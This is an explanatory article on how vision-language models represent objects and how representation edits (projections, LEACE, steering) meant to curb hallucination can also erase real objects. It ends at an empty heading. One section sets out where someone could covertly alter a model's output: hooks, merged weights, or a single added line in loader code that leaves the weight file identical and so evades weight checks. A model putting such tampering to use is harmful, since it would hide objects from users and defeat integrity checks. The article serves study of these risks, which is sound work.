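# Representation Edits That Make Vision-Language Models Miss Real Objects

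## How vision-language models represent what they see, and how those representations are edited

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and describe a scene to someone who cannot see it. The usual design connects an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model, which takes in those lists and produces words.

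Vision-language models sometimes mention things that are not in the image, an error called hallucination. One remedy is to edit the numbers inside the model. Researchers look for the pattern that represents an object, such as a dog, and subtract it so that the model stops mentioning a dog that isn't there. The same edit can also make the model miss a real object, either as a side effect of the remedy or because someone intended it.

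### From pixels to an answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the model LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and published its code and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Much of the research on editing uses LLaVA or its successor LLaVA-1.5, whose design is simple enough that we can trace how it processes one photograph. Suppose the photograph shows a person, a dog, a bicycle, a bench and a car.

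LLaVA-1.5 scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches. Its 24-layer image encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The encoder gives each patch a vector of 1,024 numbers. A two-layer network called the connector (*OnceSelect*, 2026) then converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the size the language model uses for words. The resulting 576 vectors are the image tokens.

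The language model receives the 576 image tokens followed by the tokens of the user's question. Each of its 32 layers adds two terms to every token's vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from a small network that works on each position alone. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The model picks a word or fragment using these scores, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

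Each token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, and the image comes before the question. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the image tokens can therefore contain only information from the picture, whatever the user asks. An edit that removes "dog" from the image tokens thus affects every question about that picture.

Information about an object is mostly in the image tokens at the object's location. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced selected image tokens with an average token and checked whether LLaVA-1.5 still named the object. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, and kept only those in which the model missed the object when noise covered it, so that it could not infer the object from context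 alone. Replacing the tokens for the object's own patches and the ring around them, about 33 tokens, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had named it. Replacing 40 random tokens did so in 2%. Replacing the same 33 tokens had less effect on direct questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?", changing the answer from yes to no in 51% of cases.

Newer models differ in how they feed the image into the language model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared five of them in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. InternVL3 uses a connector much as LLaVA does, while Llama-3.2-Vision brings the image in through 8 dedicated attention layers out of 40. An edit written for LLaVA's image tokens must therefore be applied at a different point in Llama-3.2-Vision.

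### Hidden states, directions and how to read them

A hidden state is the model's vector for one token at one layer. In LLaVA-1.5 it has 4,096 dimensions. Much of the research assumes that a concept such as "dog" corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly it indicates a dog. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, get a direction from text by running an object's name through the language model and keeping the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer. Another common method subtracts the average hidden state for images without dogs from the average for images with dogs.

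With a direction *d* of length 1 in hand, the simplest edit to a hidden state *h* is a projection:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

The product h · d measures how much "dog" the state contains. At α = 1 the edit removes exactly that amount, and at higher values it removes more, so the state's component along d changes sign. ProjectAway, Jiang and colleagues' algorithm for erasing a named object, is an edit of this kind. Steering is cruder because it adds the same vector to every hidden state, whatever the state contains.

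The logit lens shows what a hidden state holds. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for text-only models. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally produces the final word scores, which ranks the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. The lens partly works on LLaVA's image tokens, even though LLaVA isn't trained to make them resemble words. Neo and colleagues applied it to 170 COCO images with large objects. At the best layer for each image, on average around layer 26, the object's name was the top word for 23.7% of the object's patches. Jiang and colleagues defined the model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability that the object's name reached at any patch and any layer. They found that this confidence was higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones.

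A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to answer one question, such as whether the image contains a dog. It can detect patterns that never appear as a top word in the logit lens. Veikherman and colleagues compared several methods of reading object colours from LLaVA-1.6, scoring each by how often it rates a true colour above a false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A method that used only the highest word probability scored 0.79. A linear probe scored 0.93, and a probe that tracked how the right colour word ranks against its rivals across all layers scored 0.97. Because probes can find information that word probabilities don't show, an object's absence from the logit lens is poor evidence that its representation has been removed.

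### Four places to intervene

Someone who wants to change what a model reports can alter the pixels, the hidden states while the model runs, the weights, or the code that defines the model. These require very different kinds of access.

Almost anyone can change the pixels a model receives without changing the model itself. This includes the user who uploads the picture, the owner of a website from which the model fetches it, and a person who places a printed pattern in front of a camera.

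Changing a model's hidden states requires control of the machine it runs on. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and classifies 48 of them as interventions on hidden states, more than at any other site. That count partly reflects the review's focus on steering. These methods need hooks, which are pieces of code that read and overwrite vectors during a computation. A company that hosts a model, an intruder on its servers, or anyone who has downloaded an open model can install hooks, but a customer who only sends requests to a hosted service cannot. The operator can also apply an edit to only some requests.

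The developer controls a model's weights at first, but anyone can retrain an open model and publish the result under a similar name. Most backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present, are also stored in the weights. An edit to the activations, applied by hooks while the model runs, can sometimes be made in the weights instead. The last step of LLaVA-1.5's connector multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so a fixed projection of the image tokens can be permanently multiplied into both. The edited model then gives the same answers as the hooked one without using hooks.

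The code that runs a model gets less attention. A program loads the model file and runs its layers in order, and one extra line in that program can perform the subtraction. The weight file stays byte-for-byte identical to the published one, so checking the weights alone would not reveal the edit. Anyone who writes, packages or deploys the program could add the line.

### Measuring what a model gets wrong and what it leaves out

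Omission, the counterpart of hallucination, is the failure to report something that is in the image. The standard measures treat the two very unequally.

The oldest hallucination measure still in general use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It covers COCO's 80 object types. A program finds the objects a caption mentions, allowing for synonyms, and compares them with the human labels and captions for that image. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately did not count omissions, because a caption is not expected to list everything and many visually impaired users care more about correctness than completeness. That was reasonable for one-sentence captions, but researchers now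 use CHAIR to judge long descriptions. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), for example, applies it to 500 COCO images with the prompt "Please describe the image in detail."

Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

| Objects in the caption | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| person, dog, bicycle, bench, car | 0% | 100% |
| person, dog, bicycle, bench, *handbag* (absent) | 20% | 80% |
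| person, bicycle, bench, car | 0% | 80% |
| person | 0% | 20% |

The one-word caption scores better on CHAIR than the second caption, which gets four objects right. CHAIR also gives the caption without the dog the same perfect score as the complete caption, so it would not detect that a model never mentions dogs.

Training a model only to hallucinate less can also make it mention fewer real objects. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) describes a run in which the open model InstructBLIP was rewarded only for lowering CHAIRi, the share of its object mentions that are hallucinated. CHAIRi fell from 27.1% to 6.3%, but coverage fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. Adding coverage to the reward lowered hallucination almost as much, to 6.8%, and kept coverage at 70.2%, so the loss of coverage came from the choice of reward. Methods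 that weren't trained on CHAIR often reduce coverage too. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three models and named this pattern "risk suppression". On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and coverage had a correlation of 0.73, but that figure is based on only a handful of methods, and two of the six reduced hallucination without losing coverage.

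*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that CHAIR scores could double after a small change in the prompt's wording, so it introduced POPE, which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, which is the hardest setting. A typical run, as described in *Nullu* (2024), asks six questions about each of 500 images. A model that always answers no gets 50% accuracy and zero recall, so POPE can reveal omissions if researchers report recall alongside accuracy. A variant called OPOPE returns to captions and weights precision so heavily that omissions barely affect the score. By its formula, a caption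 with perfect precision and 20% recall scores 0.87, while a caption with 80% precision and 80% recall scores only 0.80.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, labelled every visible object in 1,004 images, including carpets and floors. AMBER scores free descriptions for both hallucination and coverage (called Cover), which makes it the most useful of the three for finding omissions. However, the combined AMBER Score excludes Cover. In the yes/no part, "recall" is the share of questions with the true answer "no" that the model gets right, which is nearly the reverse of recall in POPE. The questions about whether an object exists concern only absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get them all right. AMBER's figures also cannot be compared directly with those from CHAIR on COCO, because AMBER averages image by image while CHAIR pools all mentions, as *Mitigating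 Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

### Lost information and lost reports

All of these measures are based on the model's answers, which can omit the dog for two reasons. In a loss of information, the dog's presence can no longer be recovered from the edited hidden states. In a loss of report, it can still be recovered, but the model does not mention the dog. A different prompt or a counter-edit might restore a lost report, while lost information is gone from every later layer that depends on those states.

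A probe can separate the two cases. The experimenter runs the edited model on images with and without dogs, collects hidden states from the edited layer or later, trains a probe on some of the images and tests it on the rest. The probe must be trained after the edit, since one fitted earlier may fail merely because the states have moved. The choice of tokens also matters. If the edit changes the image tokens at layer 19, the question's tokens may already have picked up information about the dog from them in the previous 18 layers, and a probe on the image tokens alone would miss it.

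The second case, in which a model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, is common even in unedited models. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, for the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, and probed the hidden states whenever the answer was wrong. The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But a probe may guess "dog" from a leash, or fail to extract a signal that is there. To allow for false detections, they added enough noise to the object in the picture to weaken the evidence without changing the right answer, and measured how often the probe still reported evidence. If noisy images are a fair stand-in for missing evidence, the evidence was encoded but unused in at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's. To allow for missed signals, they blurred the object's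 surroundings to make it stand out, which gave an upper limit that is not very informative.

They also tried to fix the wrong answers by strengthening the model's attention to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, which supports the distinction between the two groups. But about three quarters of the first group stayed wrong, so it isn't always easy to make the rest of the model use information that a probe can recover.

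## What a linear erasure removes in theory

The projection edit is simple enough that we can work out its effects on paper. For a hidden state k, a direction t of length 1 and a strength a, it is

k′ = k − a (k · t) t

Taking the dot product of both sides with t, and using t · t = 1, gives the new reading along t:

k′ · t = (1 − a)(k · t)

The edit multiplies the component along t by 1 − a and leaves everything perpendicular to t unchanged. In ProjectAway, Jiang and colleagues edit an image token only when k · t is positive, so a token that already counts against the object stays unchanged.

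### A clear dog, a distant dog and a hallucinated dog

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, and the first represents "dog". A clear dog gives the state (2.0, 1.0). A distant real dog gives (0.4, 1.0), and so does a hallucinated dog, perhaps caused by a leash in the picture. The model reports a dog when the first coordinate exceeds 0.3. The table shows only the first coordinate because the second stays at 1.0 at every erasure strength.

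| Strength a | Clear dog | Distant dog | Hallucinated dog | What the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | all three |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | the clear dog |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 3.5 | −5 | −1 | −1 | nothing |

At a = 0.5 the hallucination disappears and the clear dog remains, as intended, but the distant dog disappears too. No value of a can separate the distant dog from the hallucinated one, because their states are identical and the edit depends only on the state. In a real model the two states would probably differ somewhere among thousands of dimensions, and a more sophisticated remedy could use that difference, but a projection along "dog" depends only on the dog reading.

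A weak projection has the same effect as a stricter threshold. At a = 0.5, the model's output includes a dog only if the original reading exceeded 0.6, rather than 0.3. Any strength from 0.25 to just under 0.85 removes both faint dogs in this example and keeps the clear one. The remedy therefore works to the extent that real objects give stronger readings than hallucinated ones, and the real objects it removes are those with weak readings.

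The strengths also differ in whether they destroy information. At a = 0.5, doubling the first coordinate undoes the edit, and at a = 3.5, dividing it by −2.5 does. Only a = 1 sets every reading to the same value, which cannot be undone. The most drastic edit in the table, a = 3.5, causes only a loss of report, because a probe trained after the edit could find the dog as easily as before, with the sign reversed. Under ProjectAway's condition, however, a token that starts at −1 stays there, and at a = 3.5 the distant dog also lands on −1, so a probe could not tell the two apart from this coordinate.

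### What happens to a wolf

Suppose the model also has a "wolf" direction w, again of length 1, whose cosine with the "dog" direction t is 0.8. Then w = 0.8 t + 0.6 u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to t. Full projection along "dog" removes the 0.8 t and leaves 0.6 u. The remaining signal along w is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36% of the original.

An edit of strength a leaves a share 1 − a c² of the original reading, where c is the cosine between the two directions. Here c = 0.8. If the model reports a wolf when the reading is above the same threshold of 0.3, then after full projection (a = 1) it still reports a wolf whose initial reading was 1.0, but not one whose initial reading was 0.8. Above a strength of about 1.56 the sign flips, and at a = 3.5 the reading is −1.24 times the original, which is strong evidence against a wolf that is in the image. None of these edits removes the component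 along u, so a retrained probe could still detect the wolf.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for image generators. It studies edits that compute a new weight matrix in one least-squares step, balancing the removal of one concept against the preservation of others. If the target and a preserved concept overlap by a factor λ, on a scale that accounts for all the listed concepts, the edit disturbs the preserved concept at least λ times as much as the target. Including a preservation term in the objective does not prevent this.

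Their remedy allows only weight changes that have no effect on the listed concepts. For the dog and the wolf, it would still subtract along t, but measure the amount along v, the direction in the same plane that is perpendicular to w:

k′ = k − (k · v / 0.6) t

This removes a pure dog vector completely and leaves a pure wolf vector unchanged. But dividing by 0.6 amplifies anything else that lies along v. At a cosine of 0.99, the divisor would be about 0.14 and the amplification about sevenfold. The method also protects only the concepts that someone has listed.

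### When a linear probe can learn nothing

A projection removes the information along one chosen direction, but a probe can use another. The standard guarantee against every linear probe is linear guardedness. Under the definition in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), hidden states linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A constant guess gives every image the same answer, such as "30% chance of a dog" in a collection where 30% of images contain one.

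Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for images with the concept and images without it, or equivalently, when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. A linear predictor's average output over all dog images equals its output for the average dog state. If the average state is the same for images without dogs, the predictor's average output is also the same for both groups. Variation around that average can't lower a convex loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well.

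A plain projection at a = 1 along the difference between the two averages makes them equal, so it achieves linear guardedness, but projecting along another direction generally doesn't. For example, if the average dog state differs from the average no-dog state by (1.0, 0.5), deleting the first coordinate leaves a gap of 0.5 in the second that a probe can find. ProjectAway uses a direction derived from the object's name, which isn't guaranteed to match the difference between averages over images.

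### The LEACE formula

Many affine edits achieve linear guardedness, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

- x is the hidden state and μ is the average state over all images.
- W is the whitening matrix, computed from the covariance of the states. It rescales and mixes the coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
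- P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. For a yes/no concept there is at most one.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

Reading from right to left, the formula centres the state, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For a yes/no concept, if the covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, this simplifies to

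r(x) = x − [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the two averages. LEACE thus moves states along the same line as a projection on δ. The difference lies in how it measures the amount to subtract, which takes into account how the coordinates vary together.

For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Suppose also that dog images differ from other images, on average, only in the first coordinate. A plain projection sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE replaces it with half the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. The mean squared change is 0.75 for LEACE and 1 for the projection.

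After the erasure, a model that reports a dog whenever the first coordinate exceeds 0.3 would report one in every image whose second coordinate exceeds 0.6, whether or not the image contains a dog. Linear guardedness limits what a probe can learn from the states, but a fixed model may still report dogs from states that contain no linear evidence of them.

LEACE is one of several linear erasure methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes an older one, INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the directions it found. A newer method, SPLINCE, removes the covariance with one label while keeping the covariance with another, so it could erase "dog" and protect "wolf". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that a linear probe retrained without regularization after the edit makes the same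 predictions whether the eraser was LEACE or SPLINCE. But the later layers of a vision-language model stay fixed after such an edit, so the choice of eraser can still change the model's answers.

These guarantees cover only the states that the eraser edits. At the next layer, attention can copy information about "dog" back in from an unedited token. Belrose and colleagues' "concept scrubbing" applies LEACE at every layer in turn for a similar reason.

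### When steering is erasure

People often call any edit to hidden states steering, including some that fit the LEACE framework. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) use "erasure mode" to mean the a = 1 projection, h − (h · s) s, where s is the difference between the average states with and without the concept, scaled here to length 1. They proved that this projection is a special case of LEACE when the hidden states have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Then μ is zero and whitening does nothing, so both drop out of the LEACE formula.

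Hidden states don't usually satisfy these conditions, in which case erasure mode still makes the two averages equal but changes the states more than necessary. The mean matters as much as the covariance. If the dog reading averages 0.5 over ordinary photographs, a projection sets it to 0 in all of them, which is unusually low even for a picture without a dog. LEACE leaves the overall average unchanged.

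Gaintseva and colleagues also analysed a = 2, which reflects the state and turns a reading of 2.0 into −2.0. Under the same conditions, this is the smallest affine change that reverses the sign of the covariance between the states and the label. A projection along the difference of averages multiplies that covariance by 1 − a at any strength a. At a = 3.5, the covariance has the opposite sign and is 2.5 times as large, so the edit is far from an erasure in the sense of linear guardedness.

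Unlike linear erasure, adding the same steering vector to every state removes no information. It moves both averages equally and leaves the differences between states intact, so a probe retrained on the shifted states does exactly as well as before. This holds even if the model stops mentioning dogs after the edit.

### What nonlinear readers can still recover

A nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept when the average state is the same with and without it. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for dogs facing right, −1 for dogs facing left and 0 when there is no dog, and dogs face each way equally often. The average is 0 with or without a dog, so the states linearly guard "dog", but the square of the coordinate is 1 when there is a dog and 0 when there isn't.

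*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that, even without squaring, a linear classifier with three or more classes can leak an erased concept completely, while one with two classes cannot under certain assumptions. In the example, a classifier could give "right" the score x, "left" the score −x and "neither" a constant 0.5. Each score is linear in the coordinate x, and the class with the highest score shows whether there is a dog. A vision-language model ends in the same kind of step, with one linear score for every word in its vocabulary.

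He and colleagues measured how much information about an erased attribute survives in practice. They applied LEACE to the outputs of four image encoders, including a version of CLIP, for face photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling. They then trained classifiers to recover the erased attribute and scored them by how often a face with the attribute ranked above one without it (0.5 is again guessing). On the data used to fit LEACE, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

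LEACE leaves a little linearly readable information in the representations of new faces because it only estimates the averages and covariances. He and colleagues show that the squared residual gap grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples, so the 4,096-dimensional states of LLaVA-1.5 need a large fitting set. A probe scoring at chance on the fitting data is not evidence of erasure, since LEACE produces that score by construction.

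*Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) gives some reason to think that a vision-language model would use what these classifiers found, even though, unlike them, it was not trained to find the erased attribute. Bhattacharjee replaced the image tokens covering an object in LLaVA-1.5 with synthetic tokens for an object that was absent. The model named the absent object in 6.7% of captions when the synthetic tokens were identical copies of that object's average token. It named the object in 52.7% when they were random tokens with the right average and covariance, about as often as with tokens taken from a real object (50.0%). When the average came from one concept and the covariance from another, the model named the concept that supplied the covariance more often (35.3% against 22.7%), although the difference was not significant when the two concepts swapped roles. LLaVA evidently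 uses the way an object's tokens vary, and an edit that only equalizes averages leaves much of that variation in place.

Unedited models also hold visual information in a form that linear methods miss. *iLens* (2026) decoded early image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B by passing them through later nonlinear computation, and recovered concepts that the linear methods it tested did not. An edit guided by a linear probe could therefore miss part of how the model represents "dog".

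### What complete erasure costs

An edit also stops nonlinear classifiers only if it makes the full distribution of states the same with and without a dog. LEACE removes a single dimension for a yes/no concept, but Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, had to remove far more. They erased gender from vectors that represent short biographies, then trained neural networks to recover it. Before the edit, these networks identified gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing.

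| Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|---|
| all | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Part of this cost comes from the method, which uses only orthogonal projections, but some of it is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the bound

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where X is the original state, Z is the erased state and A is the concept. The left side is the information, in bits, that the erased state retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original state that remains once we know whether the concept is present. The proof rests on the fact that the erasure sees only X, so everything Z contains came from X. Part of that information is about A, and perfect erasure makes this part zero. The rest cannot exceed what there is to know about X beyond A.

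For example, suppose half of all photographs show a dog in a park, a quarter show an empty park and a quarter show an empty kitchen. A photograph with a dog must be of a park, while one without a dog could equally be of a park or a kitchen, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The bound is therefore half a bit, out of an original 1.5. An erasure can reach it by giving empty parks one code, kitchens another, and each dog photograph one of the two codes at random. The codes then reveal nothing about whether there is a dog, but half of the dog photographs now have the code for a kitchen. An erasure can therefore keep as much information as the bound allows and still misdescribe some of the pictures.

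The proof assumes that the number of possible states is finite and that no state occurs both with and without the concept. The distant and hallucinated dogs share a state, so they would violate the second assumption. The paper also considers imperfect erasure, where each bit retained beyond the bound leaks at least one bit about the concept.

Simai and colleagues proved that an erasure removes a concept completely and keeps everything else if the erased state is independent of the concept and the original can be reconstructed exactly from the erased state and the concept's value. Their proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Dogs in photographs often appear with leashes and in parks, so erasing "dog" has to remove some information about the dog's surroundings or leave some evidence of the dog.

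### Leaks and damage within subgroups

The same correlation causes a less obvious problem for linear erasure. Suppose half of a collection's photographs are outdoor scenes, and a dog appears in 80% of the outdoor photographs and 20% of the indoor ones. Suppose also that one coordinate of the representation is 1 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones, whether or not they contain a dog. Its average is 0.8 over photographs with a dog and 0.2 over those without. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so erasing the dog concept must also change this coordinate.

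An eraser that keeps the gap of 1 between outdoor and indoor scenes has to lower the dog photographs by 0.6 relative to the rest. An outdoor photograph then has a reading of 0.4 if it contains a dog and 1.0 if it doesn't. Among outdoor photographs, this coordinate carried no information about dogs before the erasure, but now it does. Outdoor scenes that contain a dog are also harder to recognize as outdoor. He et al. proved more generally that if a concept and another label are correlated, no edit can linearly guard the concept both overall and within each subgroup while keeping a linear signal for the other label.

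The same pattern appeared in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The concept to erase was a chest tube, and the label to keep was pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. After LEACE, a linear detector's score for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Before the edit, the detector found pneumothorax more reliably in patients with a tube than in those without one, but afterward the reverse was true. Classifiers could still detect the tube within the diagnostic groups, with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870.

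A small neural network retrained on the edited data lost only 0.021 in detecting pneumothorax, so most of the evidence remained in nonlinear form. A frozen vision-language model is not retrained and could lose more. He and colleagues' variant of LEACE removes the differences within each diagnostic group and leaves the overall correlation alone. It kept the linear detector at 0.865 with about the same leakage, but it needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis.

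### How far concepts overlap

With dog and wolf, two directions overlapped. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, consider regions instead, which cover concepts of any shape. Their overlap coefficient κ is the fraction of a concept's region that lies inside the regions of other concepts. They proved a lower bound on the damage from erasure in models that generate images from text:

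γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Here γ is the average distance that the edit moves the internal states for other concepts, ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and L is an upper limit on how fast the model's output can change with its internal state. The bound also assumes that a successful erasure moves the target's own states by at least some minimum distance.

To estimate κ, they collected internal states from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many of a concept's states lay close to a state of some neighbouring concept. They got 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog". Erasing "dog" also did more damage to neighbouring concepts. With STEREO, one of the most thorough erasure methods they tested, the model's score for generating neighbouring concepts was about 32 out of 100 after erasing "castle" and about 2 after erasing "dog".

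These numbers are weak evidence about how a vision-language model would confuse dogs with wolves. The neighbours of "dog" in this study include "puppy" and "labrador", which anyone erasing dogs would want to erase too. The states also came from text prompts, whereas a photograph of a wolf contains visual detail that the word "wolf" does not. The overlap varies even between generators. By the same kind of estimate, nine of ten concepts overlapped in SDXL's text encoder, but none of the five tested did in an encoder used by FLUX.

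The geometric argument also applies to perception. If some wolves and some dogs produce the same state at the edited layer, any edit that depends only on that state changes both in the same way. To learn how often this happens in LLaVA, someone would have to collect its image tokens at that layer for photographs of both animals and measure how much they overlap.

### The layers after the edit

This algebra describes only the edited state, but the model's answer depends on the layers that follow. Those layers may never have used the erased direction. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) used linear erasure to remove up to 128 dimensions that identify a text's language in multilingual encoders, and found no evidence that the encoders relied on them.

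Later layers can also compensate for a missing signal, which is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that in text-only models, components with little influence can become important once researchers remove the main ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a simple explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved this signal in steps from its normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured how 81 later components responded.

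For 68 of them, the response was linear. Of these, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which oppose the signal even in the unedited model. Their opposition weakens as the signal does, so part of the verdict remains. If the neutral midpoint is zero, a projection at a = 1 corresponds to Ahmad and colleagues' midpoint and a = 2 to full reversal. Beyond full reversal the responses levelled off, so the linear rule would not predict what happens at a = 3.5. No one has shown that the rule applies to a model describing a photograph.

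The image may also reach the later layers by another route. In DeepStack-style models, visual features enter at the first layer and again at deeper ones. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) degraded only the main input, shrinking the image to a few pixels, and asked about spatial relations. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points in the smaller of two Qwen models and by 26 in the larger. Clean features at the deeper layers restored 1 point in the smaller model and 19 in the larger. If erasures behave like this cruder damage, the same edit to the first set of image tokens could make one model miss an object that another from the same family still detects.

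## Experiments that erase one named object

In the two-coordinate example, a strong projection removed both the clear dog and the hallucinated one. Real models behaved differently when Jiang and colleagues used ProjectAway to erase objects that a model had named correctly as well as objects it had hallucinated. Most of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the captions, but most of the real ones stayed.

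### How ProjectAway works

Suppose a caption mentions a dog. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It takes the text direction t for the word "dog" from a chosen layer of the language model.
2. It runs the photograph through the model up to another chosen layer and takes the dot product of every image token with t.
3. Where the dot product is positive, it projects out t with strength α. It leaves the other image tokens alone.
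4. It runs the remaining layers on the edited tokens, and the model writes a new caption.

The edit applies to image tokens anywhere in the picture, including those far from the dog, but not to text tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues took t from layer 21, edited layer 19 and set α to 3.5. For InstructBLIP, they took t from layer 2, edited layer 1 and set α to 1.5. Under the projection formula, these values of α multiply a positive component by −2.5 and −0.5, respectively, so both edits reverse its sign.

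Jiang and colleagues chose these settings to protect real objects. On 500 photographs whose captions contained at least one hallucination, they erased the hallucinated objects using every pairing of the two layers, and ruled out any pairing that lowered the number of real objects in the captions. In InstructBLIP this check ruled out most pairings, for reasons they do not fully understand. From the remaining pairings they took the one that removed the most hallucinations, then looked for a value of α that removed no real objects. At high values the captions turned into nonsense and lost both real and hallucinated objects. The removal rates for real objects are therefore poor evidence of how well someone could hide an object on purpose.

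### What disappeared and what stayed

For the main test, both models captioned 5,000 random COCO photographs, and Jiang and colleagues used CHAIR to sort the objects mentioned into real and hallucinated. They erased each object separately and checked whether a new caption still mentioned it. They also erased all of a caption's hallucinated objects at once and, in a separate run, all of its real ones.

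| Model | Objects erased | Gone when erased singly | Gone when erased together |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | hallucinated | 83.3% | 74.3% |
| InstructBLIP | real | 16.2% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | hallucinated | 86.0% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | real | 6.9% | 8.3% |

When ProjectAway was used to erase real objects one at a time, about one in six disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and about one in fourteen from LLaVA's. The paper's introduction states that the method can "erase both real and hallucinated objects with high rates of removal", but the rates were high only for hallucinated objects.

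These rates cover only the objects that the edit targeted. The edited model writes a new caption, which can include other hallucinated objects. LLaVA's original captions contained 4,372 hallucinated objects. Removing 72.8% of them would leave about 1,190, but the new captions contained 3,348. If both figures cover the same set of objects, about 2,160 of the hallucinations in the new captions were not in the originals. For one photograph of four young men at a picnic table, the new caption no longer mentioned chairs or a parked car, but it added several backpacks.

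Captions also lost some real objects and gained others. Erasing all the real objects together removed 8.3% of them from LLaVA's captions, but the total number of real objects mentioned fell by only 1.5%, from 15,053 to 14,826. This implies that the new captions mentioned about 1,000 real objects that the old ones had left out. A coverage score would show only the 1.5% drop, so it would not reflect most of the removals.

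Erasing real objects also increased the number of hallucinated objects, by 5% in LLaVA and 12% in InstructBLIP. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the edit removes an object without making the caption less accurate, but this conclusion fits the LLaVA results better than the InstructBLIP results.

### Why real objects resist

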